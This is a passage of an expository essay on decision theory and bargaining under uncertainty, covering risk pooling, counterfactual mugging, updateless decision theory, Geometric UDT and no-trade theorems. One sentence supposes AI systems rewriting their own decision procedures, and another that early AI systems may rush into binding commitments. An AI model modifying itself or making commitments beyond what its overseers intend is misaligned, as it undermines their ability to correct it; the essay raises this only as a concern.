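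A person deciding alone never has this problem, because she can ignore free information that doesn't help her. Ines would lose out by ignoring this forecast, because Joel has heard it too. She does better by refusing to share if it favours her, and Joel will refuse to share if it favours him, whether or not Ines ignores it.

The farmers lose less if the forecast is less reliable. If the announcement is right 80 percent of the time, the favoured farmer expects a utility of 5.8 without pooling and the other expects 2.2. They can still agree to give the favoured farmer 40 of the 50 tonnes and the other 10, for utilities of about 6.3 and 3.2. Before the announcement, each expects about 4.7 from this arrangement. They lose about 0.3 of the gain from pooling, whereas they lose all of it with the perfect forecast.

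Information may also be useful enough to offset the harm. Suppose a warning lets the farmer on the doomed bank harvest early and save 9 tonnes instead of 1. Without any sharing, the farmers then have utilities of 7 and 3, so each expects 5, the same as if they pooled without a warning. They do best if they agree to pool before hearing the warning, because they then have 58 tonnes to divide and each gets a utility of about 5.4.

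New information can also come from an agent's own reasoning, without any observation. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. A powerful being gives one of them control of the universe, depending on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. The winner could make 10¹⁰ of its own favourite object or 10²⁰ of the loser's. Before either agent has worked out the digit, which it could do at any time, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will hand over control, since each would exchange an even chance of 10¹⁰ of its favourite object for an even chance of 10²⁰. Once they have worked it out, the winner no longer gains by handing over control. As a commenter observes, learning the digit lowers expected utility whatever the digit turns out to be.

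Dai compares this with two people who are building an AI together and must decide what goals to give it. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of their goals. If they fix the weights on their utility functions now, the weights will probably look wrong to one of them later. If they let the AI set the weights once it knows more, they avoid that regret but may lose the same kind of gain that the cake agents lose by waiting for day two. Dai leaves open which they should do and how much knowledge a bargainer should pretend not to have, though it would be strange to honour the deal one would have made before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

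Oesterheld concludes that any information that would shift the weights considerably is potentially harmful, but he doubts that this will happen often among agents in distant parts of the universe. Each agent agreed to the weights based on their total effect, and one that learns they are bad for it locally has learned very little about how they work out elsewhere.

### What keeps the losing party to its word

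The ex ante condition is enough only if the parties can't leave once they learn more. If Ines can withdraw after the flood, Joel has to ask whether she would still choose to share, and he shouldn't rely on her promise just because it was rational for her to make it.

A contract solves this by making withdrawal worse. Suppose Ines stays dry and refuses to hand over her 24 tonnes, but a court always takes them and charges her 1 tonne in costs. That leaves her with 24 tonnes and a utility of 4.9, so she prefers to hand over what she owes and have a utility of 5. She may still wish she had never signed, since her utility would then be 7. But when the tonnes are due, the contract makes her compare handing them over with going to court, rather than with keeping everything. If the court acts in only half of all cases, the extra charge has to exceed 16 tonnes before she prefers to hand them over.

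Ordinary insurance needs less enforcement against customers, because they pay their premiums in advance. A householder whose house doesn't burn down has nothing left to withhold. Only the insurer still has a promise to keep, so the arrangement depends on the insurer's honesty and reserves.

Repeated dealing can replace the court. Suppose that a farmer who fails to share once will never be able to pool again. By keeping the whole harvest, the dry farmer gains 2 this year, but gives up an expected gain of 1 in every later year. If the chance that the arrangement continues from each year to the next is δ, those later gains are worth

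δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

This is more than 2 if δ is above two-thirds. If the chance is only one-half, the later gains are worth 1 and a promise of 24 tonnes won't hold. A promise of 8 tonnes will. Keeping the 8 tonnes would be worth 0.6 to the dry farmer this year, but the arrangement still gives each farmer an expected gain of 0.7 a year, so the promise is worth keeping. Weak enforcement has much the same effect as insisting on a gain at every stage, since the parties have to settle for a smaller deal with smaller losses.

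Reputation extends this to people who may never deal with each other again. If Ines's neighbours hear that she kept her grain, she may find nobody to share with next year, even if Joel has moved away. But the neighbours must be able to find out, and to tell a broken promise from a bad harvest. Repetition and reputation also work only while the losing party might need help later. If Ines builds an embankment that will keep her farm dry for good, she has no future floods to insure against, so the threat of exclusion gives her no reason to share.

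Oesterheld's cake agents have none of these supports, since they can't communicate and use the machine only once. But they know that they think alike, which may be enough to sustain the exchange in which each always sends its cake to the other. On a vanilla day, if agent 1's refusal is evidence that agent 2 is refusing too, agent 1 should expect a payoff of 1 from refusing and 1.2 from sending.

The same reasoning doesn't give agent 1 a reason to carry out the better plan. Under the plain sum, agent 2 keeps its vanilla anyway, so if agent 1 refuses to send its own cake, it gains 1 and loses nothing through agent 2's response. Oesterheld says both agents should commit on day one, despite what he calls "a good chance of a net loss". If they can't, agent 1 will send its cake on the vanilla day only if it still judges the plan by its day-one beliefs.

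## Updateless decision theory and the choice of prior

According to updateless decision theory, agent 1 should send its cake on a vanilla day if doing so is part of the best policy by its day-one beliefs. Writers usually explain the theory with a simpler case, in which someone pays because of a coin toss they have already lost.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what you would do. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin landed tails, it is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying changes nothing else.

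Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. If you had known of the offer in advance, you could have committed yourself to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, but you hear of it only after the toss.

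LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent following causal or evidential decision theory would refuse to pay, although it would have agreed to if asked beforehand. An agent that expects such offers therefore has a reason to change how it makes decisions. The article considers this a danger in AI systems, which might rewrite themselves to remove the inconsistency.

A variant of the case makes refusing look worse. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way are certain to end up $9,900 richer, while people who always refuse get nothing. But this doesn't settle Nesov's case, because people in the variant can pay in order to get the $10,000, which nobody who is asked to pay in Nesov's case will ever receive.

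A commenter on Nesov's post compares the case with a raffle in which 100 tickets cost $100 each and one of them wins $10,000. When the seller comes to your house, only two tickets are left, and one of them is the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you, and it loses. Other commenters think you owe Bob his $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. One of them objects that you have a friendship to protect with Bob but not with Omega. Without the friendship, you would have to decide whether you owe somebody for a good gamble they took on your behalf and lost, and people who disagree about Omega will probably disagree about that too.

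### How an updateless agent decides

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory under which you should pay. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared about five months after Nesov's and did not yet use the word "updateless".

Dai asks the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all of its memories and observations, and has to return an output. To choose between outputs Y and Z, it works out what would follow if S returned Y whenever it received X, and what would follow if it returned Z. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S at certain points. If the agent doesn't know which program describes its world, it considers all the candidates at once. It then returns the output Y that maximises

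**Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)**

Here E is a possible history of all the candidate programs, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history supposing S returns Y on input X. The agent never uses X to rule out a program and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

Counterfactual mugging has two possible histories, one for each side of a coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would pay if asked, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts payment. An updateless agent still assigns each side a probability of one-half after Omega asks for the money, so it pays if Omega's predictions are accurate enough. With these sums, paying is the better policy if it makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment.

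An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best expected score is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is one-half at first and four-ninths after one red ball. An agent that updated its beliefs in the usual way would state the same numbers. The updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy, and under that policy its action at each draw depends on what it has observed.

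McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version of the theory in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input. It then picks the best mapping and uses it to look up its response to each input it receives.

A game of Oesterheld's illustrates what this adds. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter with a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If exactly five of them reply, those five get $1 billion each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If they all decide alike without using the numbers, their best option is to each reply with probability one-quarter, which gives each of them about a 5 percent chance of the money. If all twenty instead adopt the mapping "reply if my number is between 1 and 5", each has a 25 percent chance before turning the letter over. Someone who then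 finds the number 12 doesn't reply and gets nothing.

### The test that remains

An updateless party doesn't re-evaluate its policy after learning something, so it applies only the ex ante form of the participation condition, using its own prior, and never the interim or ex post form. It can therefore keep a bargain that looks bad given what it has since learned, but updatelessness gives it no reason to join one that it expects, by its prior, to lose from.

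Agent 1 is in much the same position as Nesov's payer. Under the plain sum, it gives up 1 if the machine makes vanilla, and in return it gets 2.4 more than it otherwise would if the machine makes strawberry. If agent 1 gives strawberry a probability of q, its expected gain is

**2.4q − (1 − q) = 3.4q − 1**

This is positive if q is greater than 5/17, or about 29 percent. Agent 2 likewise needs the probability of vanilla to be greater than 5/17. If the two share a prior, both gain whenever the probability of strawberry is between 5/17 and 12/17.

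Agent 1 may still prefer a plan in which each agent always sends its cake to the other. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.2(1 + q) from this exchange, which is positive whatever it believes. The plain sum is better for agent 1 than this exchange only if q is greater than 37.5 percent.

| Agent 1's probability of strawberry | No compromise | Each always sends to the other | Plain sum | Agent 1's view of the plain sum |
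|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.10 | Worse than no compromise |
| 35% | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.54 | A gain, but the exchange is better |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.20 | The best of the three |

Now suppose both agents are pessimists, each 75 percent sure that the machine will make the flavour it likes less. Each expects 1.10 from the plain sum and 1.25 without a compromise, so both refuse, even though the plain sum would give them 4.4 in total whatever the flavour, compared with 3 if they don't cooperate. They would refuse even if both were perfectly updateless and each knew that the other would keep its word, because each expects to do worse by agreeing.

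Both pessimists would accept the exchange, from which each expects 1.50. They would prefer the reverse of the plain sum's plan, with all the cake going to whoever likes it less, because each expects 0.75 × 2.2 = 1.65 from it. Critch and Russell's shifting weights also lead to this plan if the agents start with equal weights. But the plan is a bet on their disagreement, and they end up with 2.2 between them instead of 3.

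### Which prior counts

An agent's beliefs change over its lifetime, so a theory that tells it to act on its prior must specify which time's beliefs to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply to Nesov's post, asks where the probability of one-half in the calculation comes from. The person whom Omega asks for money may not have learned about the offer until she knew how the coin had landed. In that case she never assigned one-half to the coin while knowing about the offer, and has to reconstruct that probability.

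In the post on the CLR blog, Lukas Gloor mentions two starting points. One is the moment when a person understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless. The other is a prior over logical facts, which would come before any calculation about who would benefit from a compromise. An agent could also choose a state in between, such as its beliefs before it read a particular book.

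The choice of prior can decide whether a deal goes ahead. Suppose agent 1 starts with no idea what the machine makes and gives each flavour a 50 percent chance. It then reads that three-quarters of such machines make vanilla, and a day later it learns about updateless decision theory. Agent 1 would expect to lose 0.15 from the plain sum if it used the beliefs it held when it learned the theory, so it would refuse, but it would expect to gain 0.7 if it used its earlier beliefs, so it would join. If agent 2 has read the same statistics, it expects to gain 1.55 from the deal and would prefer that agent 1 use the earlier beliefs.

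The argument for the later date is that nobody can commit to a policy they have never thought of. But this makes the answer depend on when someone happens to learn about the theory. Someone who reads about it an hour before hearing that the coin landed tails should pay Omega, while someone who reads about it an hour afterwards should keep the $100. The argument for an earlier date is that the second person would also have wanted to be a payer if they had considered the question before hearing the result.

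A prior over logical facts goes back to an even earlier state of knowledge. It assigns probabilities to statements that the agent could settle by calculation, such as whether the digit of pi in Dai's case of the paperclips and staples is odd or even. In his 2009 post, Dai treats uncertainty about mathematics as an unsolved problem and assumes that the agent has some way of assigning these probabilities. Gloor says he doesn't understand logical priors and leaves the matter to others.

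The extreme case is an original position, in which a party doesn't know who it will be. Oesterheld thinks that equal weights seem reasonable from there, and that updatelessness makes the argument somewhat more appealing. From that position, the millionaire who refused to share equally with a beggar would change her mind. With the figures used earlier, her utility is 10 and his is 1 without a compromise, while the equal-weights plan gives both of them a little over 7. If she were equally likely to be either of them, and could put both utilities on one scale, she would expect 5.5 without the compromise and about 7.2 with it. But she has never been in that position. A party that doesn't know its own values also has no utility function of its own for measuring a gain, so the participation condition no longer applies to it in its usual form.

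The content of the prior matters as much as its date. Another commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, which pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused Omega. If you are going to meet exactly one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only when your prior probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33 percent. At 40 percent, you should refuse Omega, even after you have met Omega and know that you will never meet No-mega. An agent who updates would stop considering No-mega at that point, but an updateless agent still weighs it by its prior probability.

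Defenders of the theory reply that a reasonable prior gives such beings very little probability, and that those that reward refusing may roughly cancel those that reward paying. That may be true for Omega. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes many strange possibilities. These need not cancel exactly, and any remainder can affect the agent's choices long after the evidence has ruled those possibilities out.

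### Committing before learning who benefits

Information that shifts the weights can do harm, so Oesterheld thinks it is important to persuade the parties to become updateless before they learn it. They would then all commit while each still expects to gain.

Gloor doubts that they can do this in time, since most of them already suspect which side they are on. His main worry, in a passage he calls probably confused in parts, is that this could weaken the connection between the parties. In superrational cooperation, my commitment benefits me only because it is evidence that others commit too. If I commit because I have a good feeling about being on the winning side, I can't expect the same of people who lack that feeling.

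The cake maker example shows how much an agent can lose by making this mistake. Suppose both agents think strawberry is 75 percent likely. Agent 1 expects to gain 1.55 from the plain sum, so it commits. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, finds that it would lose 0.15, and doesn't commit. Agent 1's commitment is then no sign that agent 2 will send it any strawberry, so agent 1 has only promised to give away its vanilla. By its own prior, it expects to lose 0.25 from that promise. Agent 1 would be wrong to infer from their similarity that agent 2 would commit, because two agents who follow the same rule can act differently when the rule refers to their own advantage.

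Gloor thinks even small asymmetries can break the connection, but in this example that depends on why the agents commit. If both put strawberry at 55 percent, agent 1 expects to gain 0.87 and agent 2 0.53. Both will therefore commit if they follow the rule of committing to any plan that is good by their own prior. The connection fails only if agent 1 commits because the odds favour it, and would not have committed in agent 2's place.

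The connection doesn't have to be perfect. If agent 1's willingness to send vanilla makes agent 2 more likely to send strawberry by an amount d, agent 1's gain is 2.4dq − (1 − q). With the flavours equally likely, agent 1 gains only if d is more than about 42 percentage points. The threshold for Omega's offer was only one point because Omega offered 100 times what it asked for.

Gloor would rather leave updatelessness out of these compromises, partly because he doubts that people can follow through once they learn they have lost. As a cautious substitute, he suggests that a person could promise now to honour any past commitment that, after more thought, turns out to have been the rational one to make.

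### When updateless parties clash

Updatelessness solves a coordination problem within a single agent. The person who sees a coin land tails and the person who would have seen heads share a prior and a utility function, so a policy that is best for one by that prior is also best for the other. Two separate agents may share neither, so the combined result can still be disastrous even if each follows the policy that is best by its own prior.

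Suppose that when the two drivers race towards each other, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while both lose 10 if they crash. Each driver chooses a policy in advance and will be able to see the other's. A driver who plans to swerve whenever the other is committed to driving on expects the other to take advantage of this, and so expects a payoff of −1. A driver who commits to driving on whatever happens assigns probability x to the other noticing and swerving. That policy has an expected payoff of x − 10(1 − x), which is better than −1 if x is more than 9/11, or about 82 percent.

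If both drivers put x at 95 percent, each expects 0.45 from committing, so both commit and they crash. Once they can see each other's policies, each knows that its prior about the other was wrong, but an updateless driver has already decided not to act on such knowledge. A driver who updated would have swerved and lost only 1. But everybody else can exploit a driver who updates, so neither approach is safe against every opponent.

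The drivers need compatible priors, or at least similar ideas about who should give way, to avoid the crash. The theory doesn't supply either, and more intelligence may not help if each agent fixes its policy before it has learned much about the others. The pessimists who refuse the plain sum have a milder form of the same problem, since they only miss a possible gain, while the drivers lose something they already had.

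### Revising the prior

One response is to let agents correct a prior that omitted a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that are unaware of some possibilities, rather than just uncertain about them. They worry that early AI systems may rush to make commitments before others do, while the systems still know very little. Their open-minded agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then reassesses its commitments using the revised prior.

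*Open-minded updatelessness* gives an example in which Alice has to decide what to do after it occurs to her that a predictor may be crazy. She could go on judging her commitments as she did before she thought of this. In a reply to comments, the paper recommends that she instead use the prior she should have had if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now.

Counterfactual mugging can illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose the predictor might instead be a crazy one that also asks for $100 on tails, but on heads pays $10,000 only to people who would have refused. If Alice gives this possibility probability c, paying is worth 4,950(1 − c) − 50c and refusing is worth 5,000c, so paying is better if c is below 49.5 percent. If Alice now thinks she should have started with c at 60 percent, she withdraws her commitment to pay. If she thinks it should have been 20 percent, she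 pays, although she knows the coin landed tails. Either way, she has added a possibility to her prior without updating on the toss.

One commenter objects that future updates shouldn't need special treatment, because an agent should expect them, on average, to leave its beliefs unchanged. Macé and colleagues answer that their agents don't violate the version of this principle that suits agents who become aware of new hypotheses. An agent can use its current probabilities to average over findings it has imagined, but not over a hypothesis it has never considered.

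Macé and colleagues also allow an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how to choose priors, which makes its promises harder to rely on. If agent 1 is open-minded, agent 2 can trust it to send its cake on a vanilla day, since both had thought of vanilla when they made the deal. But agent 2 can't rule out that agent 1 will think of something else or come to believe that its starting probabilities were unreasonable, especially since agent 1 has a motive to look for reasons to revise its prior if it has just lost.

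Open-mindedness also doesn't help an agent that had considered every possibility and still does badly. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 for the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week, so by the original prior each payment is as good a policy as the first. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 over a toss it knows it lost, and it will keep paying. Some people find this acceptable because the policy was an excellent gamble. Others think the agent should at some point accept that it lost, and look for a rule under which it pays only some of the time.

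Bargaining can produce such a rule. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500, and it maximises the product of the amounts it would have on heads and on tails. If it pays twice, it has $300 on tails and would have had $20,500 on heads, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 200 × 30,500 = 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero. So it pays twice and then stops.

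This result depends on measuring both amounts from zero. If the agent instead measured gains from the $500 it keeps by refusing, any payment would be a loss on tails, and the version of the agent that sees tails would never agree to pay.

### Treating hypotheses as parties

A proposal called Geometric UDT turns this idea into a general method. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats each one as a party to a compromise. The disagreement point is the policy of an agent that updates on what it sees. For each hypothesis, the agent calculates how much expected utility a policy would gain over that point if the hypothesis were true. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of these gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

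In the standard example, a machine is built to give people what they value, which is either rainbows or puppies. Its builders think the two are equally likely, and the machine will learn which is true soon after they switch it on. In Rainbow World, where people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. In Puppy World, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth 0 in either world.

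An ordinary updateless machine does well here. Its best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, and its prior rates this policy at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. But people's values may extend to worlds other than their own. Those who value puppies may want there to have been puppies even if humanity had turned out to love rainbows. Suppose that each hypothesis counts both worlds equally:

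| Policy | Expected utility if only one's own world counts | Expected utility if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people there value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people there don't value | 0 | 95 |

When both worlds count, the machine always makes rainbows, even in Puppy World, where it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies.

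Geometric UDT prevents this. A machine that updates would make whichever one people value, so the disagreement point is 100 if rainbows matter and 90 if puppies do. Any policy that exceeds one of these values falls short of the other, so geometric UDT doesn't let either hypothesis do better at the other's expense.

Both hypotheses can gain if the two worlds differ in what they are good for. Suppose the resources of each world could produce these amounts:

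| | Rainbows, if rainbows matter | Puppies, if puppies matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow World | 100 | 96 |
| Puppy World | 120 | 90 |

The disagreement point is still 100 and 90. An ordinary updateless machine would again make only rainbows, for a utility of 220 if rainbows matter and 0 if puppies do. The product of the gains is highest if the machine makes only puppies in Rainbow World and uses 95 percent of the resources in Puppy World for rainbows and the rest for puppies. That yields 114 if rainbows matter and 100.5 if puppies do, for gains of 14 and 10.5.

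An ordinary updateless machine would also accept this policy if it gave rainbows a prior probability of 3/7 instead of one-half. Geometric UDT therefore amounts to replacing the agent's honest prior with one that is fairer to its hypotheses. Under the honest prior, this protection lowers the expected value by 2.75, from 110 for making only rainbows to 107.25 for the policy.

Critics object to giving up even that much. They argue that if one-half is the right probability, the machine should make only rainbows. Defenders reply that the one-half expresses the builders' uncertainty about a single set of true values. Whichever values those are, making what people value yields at least 90, whereas making only rainbows might yield nothing. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should always maximise expected utility by its own probabilities, or may give up some expected utility for a guarantee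 that holds whichever hypothesis is true.

The method also has two technical faults, which arise when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other. First, one such pair makes the product zero for every policy that harms neither. Suppose we add a hypothesis that people love tall towers and another that they hate them just as much. A policy that gives rainbows a gain of 14 and puppies a gain of 10.5 and builds no extra towers now has a product of 14 × 10.5 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the disagreement point, so the machine has no reason to prefer it. Second, if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the disagreement point for some hypotheses without harming others.

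The other fault is that the product of two losses is positive. If the machine made neither rainbows nor puppies, the product would be 9,000, compared with only 147 for the policy that produces a gain under both hypotheses. The agent therefore needs Nash's restriction to policies under which no party loses.

Under that restriction, the agent's decision depends heavily on how its prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying Omega is a loss on tails, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tossed a fair coin" is a single hypothesis covering both outcomes, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. Weighting each hypothesis by its probability makes the method less sensitive to this division, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. Similarly, if strawberry and vanilla are separate hypotheses in the cake example, agent 1 rejects the plain sum because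 it would lose 1 on a vanilla day. If they belong to one hypothesis about the machine, agent 1 accepts whenever it gives strawberry a probability above 5/17.

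## When each party has private information

Oesterheld's cake agents learn the flavour at the same time, so neither knows anything the other doesn't. In most bargains, though, the parties know different things, so one party's willingness to join is evidence about what it knows. The others should use that evidence when they work out their own gains.

Suppose Ines has privately surveyed her embankment. Joel knows that she has, but not what she found, and he proposes that they pool their harvests and take 25 tonnes each. On his own information, he still expects a utility of 5 with the deal and 4 without it. But if her embankment is sound, Ines expects 5.8 on her own and will refuse. She will accept only if it is weak. In that case Joel's farm is 80 percent likely to stay dry, so the deal lowers his expected utility by 0.8, from 5.8 to 5.

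Joel's proposal affects him only if Ines accepts, because if she refuses he gets the disagreement point, as he would have if he had kept quiet. His expected gain from proposing is therefore the probability that she accepts, multiplied by his expected gain supposing that she does. If tᵢ is again whatever party i privately knows and gᵢ(s) its gain in state s, the participation condition becomes

**Σₛ pᵢ(s | tᵢ, the others accept) · gᵢ(s) > 0**

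Joel can still find a deal that meets this condition. If he offers Ines only 10 of the 50 tonnes, she will accept when her embankment is weak, because 10 tonnes give her a utility of 3.2, more than the 2.2 she expects alone. Joel then gets 40 tonnes, for a utility of 6.3.

### Buying a company

Sometimes no offer works, as in a problem devised by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman and discussed in Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988). One company wants to buy another. Each share of the target is worth v to its present owners, where v depends on an oil exploration project and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each share would be worth 1.5v to the buyer, who would run the company better. The buyer must name a price before the project's outcome is known. The owners will know the outcome when they reply, and will accept any price of at least v.

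The owners accept a bid of $60 only if v is $60 or less. The shares that the buyer gets are then worth $30 on average to the owners and $45 to the buyer, who loses an average of $15 per share. Most people expect a profit of $15 instead, because they reason that a share is worth $50 on average to the owners and so $75 to the buyer.

| Bid | Chance that the owners accept | Average value to the owners if they accept | Average value to the buyer if they accept | Buyer's average loss if they accept |
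|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $10 | $15 | $5 |
| $60 | 60% | $30 | $45 | $15 |
| $100 | 100% | $50 | $75 | $25 |

If the owners accept a bid of b, the shares are worth on average b/2 to them and 0.75b to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of a quarter of its bid. It should bid nothing, even though a sale would always create value, averaging $25 a share. An updateless buyer should also bid nothing. By the prior, the policy of bidding b has an expected value of (b/100) × (−b/4) = −b²/400, which is negative for every positive bid up to $100. Bids above $100 have an even larger expected loss.

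The sale fails because the range of possible values is too wide. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, gives the condition for an efficient sale at a single price: the average value to the uninformed buyer must be at least as high as the highest value to the seller. Here the two figures are $75 and $100. If v were instead between $60 and $100, the average value to the buyer would be $120. The buyer could then offer $100, which the owners would always accept, and expect to gain $20.

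Few people see the trap. According to Thaler, over 90 percent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result of each. Only five learned to bid $1 or less.

People make a similar mistake in auctions, where winning is a sign that the other bidders thought the prize was worth less. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, because the students who overestimated the most tended to win. The participation condition therefore doesn't predict very well which deals people will sign, since they may join a compromise that fails the condition because they haven't asked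 why the other side is willing to join.

### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

A person's information can also be evidence about other people's information. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

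In one of Aumann's examples, two people start out believing that a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If each has tossed the coin several times and doesn't know how often the other has, a single exchange may not bring them to the same number, but they will get there if they keep exchanging their revised estimates.

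Suppose Ann and Bill have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is two-thirds and Bill's is one-third. Consider the set of all possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Whatever Ann might have learned within that set, her posterior would be two-thirds, so her average over the set is also two-thirds. By the same argument, Bill's average is one-third. But both averages use the same set and the same prior, so they must be equal, which means the two posteriors cannot differ.

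Knowing each other's posteriors isn't enough to make two people agree. Suppose somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bill each estimate the chance that it is card 1 or card 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bill learns only whether it is 4. If it is card 1, Ann's estimate is one-half and Bill's is one-third, and each can work out the other's estimate. But Bill can't rule out card 3, and if it were card 3, Ann would not know whether his estimate was one-third or 1. If they announce their estimates, they end up agreeing. When Bill says "one-third", he publicly rules out card 4. When Ann still says "one-half", Bill learns that the card is 1 or 2 and changes his estimate to one-half.

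*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that the people have common knowledge of what their common prior is and that they have common knowledge that each updates on it in the standard way. Two people could therefore share a prior and still disagree openly if, for example, one suspected the other of reasoning badly.

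### Why information alone gives no reason to trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning from beliefs to deals. Their example fits Ann and Bill's one-dollar bet on the price of oil, which Ann wins if the price rises above $100. This time they share a prior, and only their private information differs. The oil market is in one of five conditions:

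| Condition | Prior probability | Chance that oil rises above $100 | What Ann learns | What Bill learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the market is in condition 3. Ann knows it is in 3 or 4, so she thinks she has a two-thirds chance of winning. Bill knows it is in 2 or 3, so he also thinks he has a two-thirds chance. If neither thinks about why the other is willing to bet, both accept.

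Now suppose that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In condition 1, Bill knows he has an 80 percent chance of losing, so he refuses. If Ann learns "1 or 2" and Bill accepts, the condition must be 2, where she has only a 25 percent chance of winning, so she refuses. In the same way, Ann refuses in condition 5, so Bill refuses whenever he learns "4 or 5". When Ann learns "3 or 4", she can infer that Bill will accept only in condition 3, where the bet is even. She no longer expects to gain, and if she dislikes risk at all, she declines.

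Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem has four assumptions:

- Before anyone receives private information, the parties have a plan that is Pareto-optimal by their priors.
- No party likes risk for its own sake.
- The parties agree on how likely each piece of information is, given the facts that matter to them.
- After the information arrives, it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that every party likes it at least as much as not trading.

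It follows that every party is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

To see why, suppose instead that somebody strictly gains. Then there is a set of circumstances, recognisable to all the parties, in which everyone would want the trade whatever they had privately learned. Beforehand, they could have signed a contract to trade in those circumstances and no others. That contract would have been better for somebody and worse for nobody, so the original plan was not Pareto-optimal after all. Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, traces this step to the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two plans depend only on the cases in which their outcomes differ. People who violate this principle may trade because of new information.

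Under the theorem, a first compromise can still offer gains. Victoria and Paul's deal still works, because doing nothing was not Pareto-optimal for them. The theorem applies once the parties have used up such gains. After that, if a party proposes new terms because of something it has privately learned, the proposal gives the others a reason to refuse. Milgrom and Stokey report that a colleague named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would not join any club that would have him as a member.

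### Whether the parties must share a prior

The third of these assumptions is weaker than a common prior. Ann and Bill may start with different opinions about the price of oil, as long as they agree about how to interpret new evidence. A Pareto-optimal plan already includes any bet that these differences make worthwhile, and private information gives them no reason to add another.

Aumann's theorem requires the full common prior. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, every disagreement comes from a difference in information. Aumann grants that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He replies that such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in updating. Halevy mentions the objection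 that economists let people's tastes differ without explanation, so they shouldn't require people's priors to match.

Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls another dispute, from the 1990s, involving Faruk Gul and Aumann. If people had private information from the start, they never held a prior, so it is unclear what a common prior would mean. One answer is to ask only whether their present beliefs could have come from a common prior. If they could, then by Samet's result the parties have no bet to make. Morris traces that result to his own 1991 thesis and to earlier work by Nau and McCardle.

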